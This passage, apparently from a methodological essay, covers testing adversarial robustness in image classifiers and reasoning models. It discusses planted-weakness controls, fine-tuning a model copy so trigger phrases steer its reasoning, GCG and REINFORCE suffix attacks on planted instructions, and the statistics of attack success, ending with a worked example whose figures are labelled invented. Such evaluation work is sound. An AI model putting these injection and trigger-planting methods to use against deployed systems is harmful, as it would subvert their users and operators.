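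3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge point is now an adversarial example for the original image. If it doesn't, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this modified classifier, and also try about as many random points as the attack made queries.

An attack passes the test if it finds a planted weakness on at least 95% of the images. The attacks from eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. In one case, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing that and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the success rate to 100%, and the defence's real accuracy under attack dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less.

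The control has to be hard enough to catch a weak attack. For one defence, random guessing found the planted weakness more than 75% of the time, and a flawed attack passed. The control also missed an attack that used the classifier's own label instead of the correct one, because the two are always the same in the modified classifier. Four of the improved attacks failed the control even though they had broken the defences, probably because even stronger attacks were possible. A good attack can also fail if the control is too hard, so Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random guessing then does almost as well, passing the control is little evidence that the attack is strong.

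Testing a reasoning model would require a different control. One option is to fine-tune a copy of the model so that certain phrases in the untrusted text lead its reasoning to the bad answer, while keeping chain lengths and sampling settings the same. The tester confirms that the phrases work, say on 80% of new chains, and then runs the attack on the copy without giving the attack those phrases.

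A single secret phrase would be far too hard to find. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases, and if a nearly correct phrase has no effect, a search can't tell when it is getting closer. The tester can make the control easier by planting many phrases, or by training the copy so that partial matches work some of the time.

The planted weakness should also change the answer by changing the chain of reasoning. Zimmermann and colleagues faced a similar problem with defences that add a detector for suspicious images, because an attack could pass the basic control without taking the detector into account. They added an inverted version, in which the attack has to find an image that the detector does flag. Similarly, a fixed-chain attack could easily find a phrase that changes the answer directly, but still be useless against a weakness that changes the reasoning. Swapping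 chains would show which kind of weakness the tester has planted.

An easier control is to run the gradient attack on models that another attack has already broken. Shah and colleagues' trained attackers succeeded nearly every time against five open reasoning models. If a gradient attack can change the same parts of the prompt as those attackers but still fails on these models, the problem is probably the attack.

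### How much compute to give the attack

Testers often give an attack the same compute at every thinking budget, which can make a model look more robust at long budgets because the attack gets fewer steps. Compute that covers 500 steps with 500-token chains covers only about 50 with 5,000-token chains. The tester should run at least as many steps at long budgets as at short ones, and use more chains per step because the gradient is noisier. Nasr and colleagues argue against any limit on the attacker's compute, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how much compute it takes to break.

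The next step is to keep doubling the attack's compute at each thinking budget until its success rate levels off. Adding steps can have a different effect from adding averaging. When Popovic and colleagues added noise to an image transformer, its accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.4% under a one-step attack that averaged its gradients over the noise, but fell from 42.3% to 40.6% under a ten-step attack that also averaged its gradients. A tester who had increased only the averaging would have reported a small gain.

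An attack that has stopped improving isn't necessarily strong. Pintor and colleagues tested six well-regarded robust classifiers with standard attacks that had levelled off. Even with no limit on how much they could change an image, the attacks failed on two to ten of the ten images tried for each classifier, although altered images that would fool it certainly existed.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* counted the steps an attack needed to succeed, up to a limit of 100. A tester who uses this measure should separately report the share of attacks that reach the limit without succeeding, and raise the limit where possible.

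### How many samples to take

Results should include both the success rate per reply and the share of tasks on which the attack works at least once in n tries, because attacks that score alike on one measure can differ on the other. Beyer and colleagues ran five GCG steps against Llama 3.1 8B. With one reply, the attack succeeded 22% of the time when it aimed for a fixed opening phrase and 23% when it aimed for an unpredictable first word. With 50 replies, the rates were 46% and 64%.

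Temperature also needs to stay fixed. When Beyer and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 replies with no attack text, success on the same model peaked at a temperature near 1.0 and fell sharply above it, because the replies became incoherent.

Zero successes don't mean a zero success rate. If an attack has a success rate of p, the chance that it fails n independent times is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

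(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails 300 times in a row, its true success rate could be as high as 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 failures in a row. The limit applies only to the attack the tester ran, so a better prompt could succeed much more often.

The samples also have to be independent. Ten replies to each of 30 tasks make 300 samples, but they are weak evidence about tasks the tester didn't try. If none of the 30 tasks breaks, up to about 10% of similar tasks could still break every time.

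Testing the same tasks at both reasoning budgets makes real differences easier to detect. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* used McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose outcome differs between the two conditions. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 of 200 tasks at a short budget and 60 at a long one. If it succeeds on 35 tasks only at the short budget and 15 only at the long one, the p-value is about 0.007. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives about 0.035.

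### An invented evaluation

The model and figures in this example are invented. A tester plants an instruction in each of 200 tasks, optimises a 20-token suffix with GCG and a fixed-chain loss, and then samples ten new replies per task. The attack succeeds on 40% of replies with a thinking budget of 500 tokens and on 5% with a budget of 8,000.

The gap is much too large to be noise. Even if all ten replies to a task always agreed, the standard errors would be about 3.5 and 1.5 percentage points. When the tester runs the tasks without a planted instruction, the model almost never gives the attacker's answer at either budget, so ordinary mistakes can't explain the drop.

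The next table gives two possible sets of follow-up results at 8,000 tokens. At 500 tokens, the gradient-free search is the strongest attack, succeeding on 42% of replies, and the original attack finds a planted weakness in 95% of tasks.

| Follow-up at 8,000 tokens | If gradients were obfuscated | If the model was more robust |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with new chains at every step | 34% | 7% |
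| Prompts found with a fixed seed, tested on new seeds | 28% | 5% |
| Prompts transferred from 500 tokens | 25% | 3% |
| Gradient-free search at equal cost | 38% | 8% |
| Original attack with 16 times the compute | 22%, still rising | 7%, level |
| Planted weakness found by the original attack | 15% of tasks | 94% of tasks |

In the obfuscation column, four other methods find prompts that work on at least a quarter of replies. The original attack missed these prompts and most of the planted weaknesses. The strongest attacks succeed on 42% of replies at the short budget and 38% at the long one, so the gain shrinks from 35 points to four.

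In the robustness column, the strongest attack at the long budget reaches only 8%, so the gain is still 34 points. The planted weakness makes this result more credible, because the original attack found it through 8,000 tokens of reasoning. Someone may still invent a better attack, but the tester has good reason to think that longer reasoning helped.

Real results would probably fall between the two columns. If REINFORCE reached 18% and no other attack did better, the gain would be 24 points, and 11 of the original 35 points would have come from a poor attack. If the original attack found the planted weakness in only 15% of tasks, but the gradient-free search found it in 90% and reached only 8% on the real model, the search would be the only evidence of robustness.

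The remaining 8% matters most if it is spread evenly over the tasks. An attacker with 20 tries would then succeed on about 81% of the tasks, compared with 8% if the attack always works on the same 16. The tester's existing ten replies per task would be enough to tell these cases apart.
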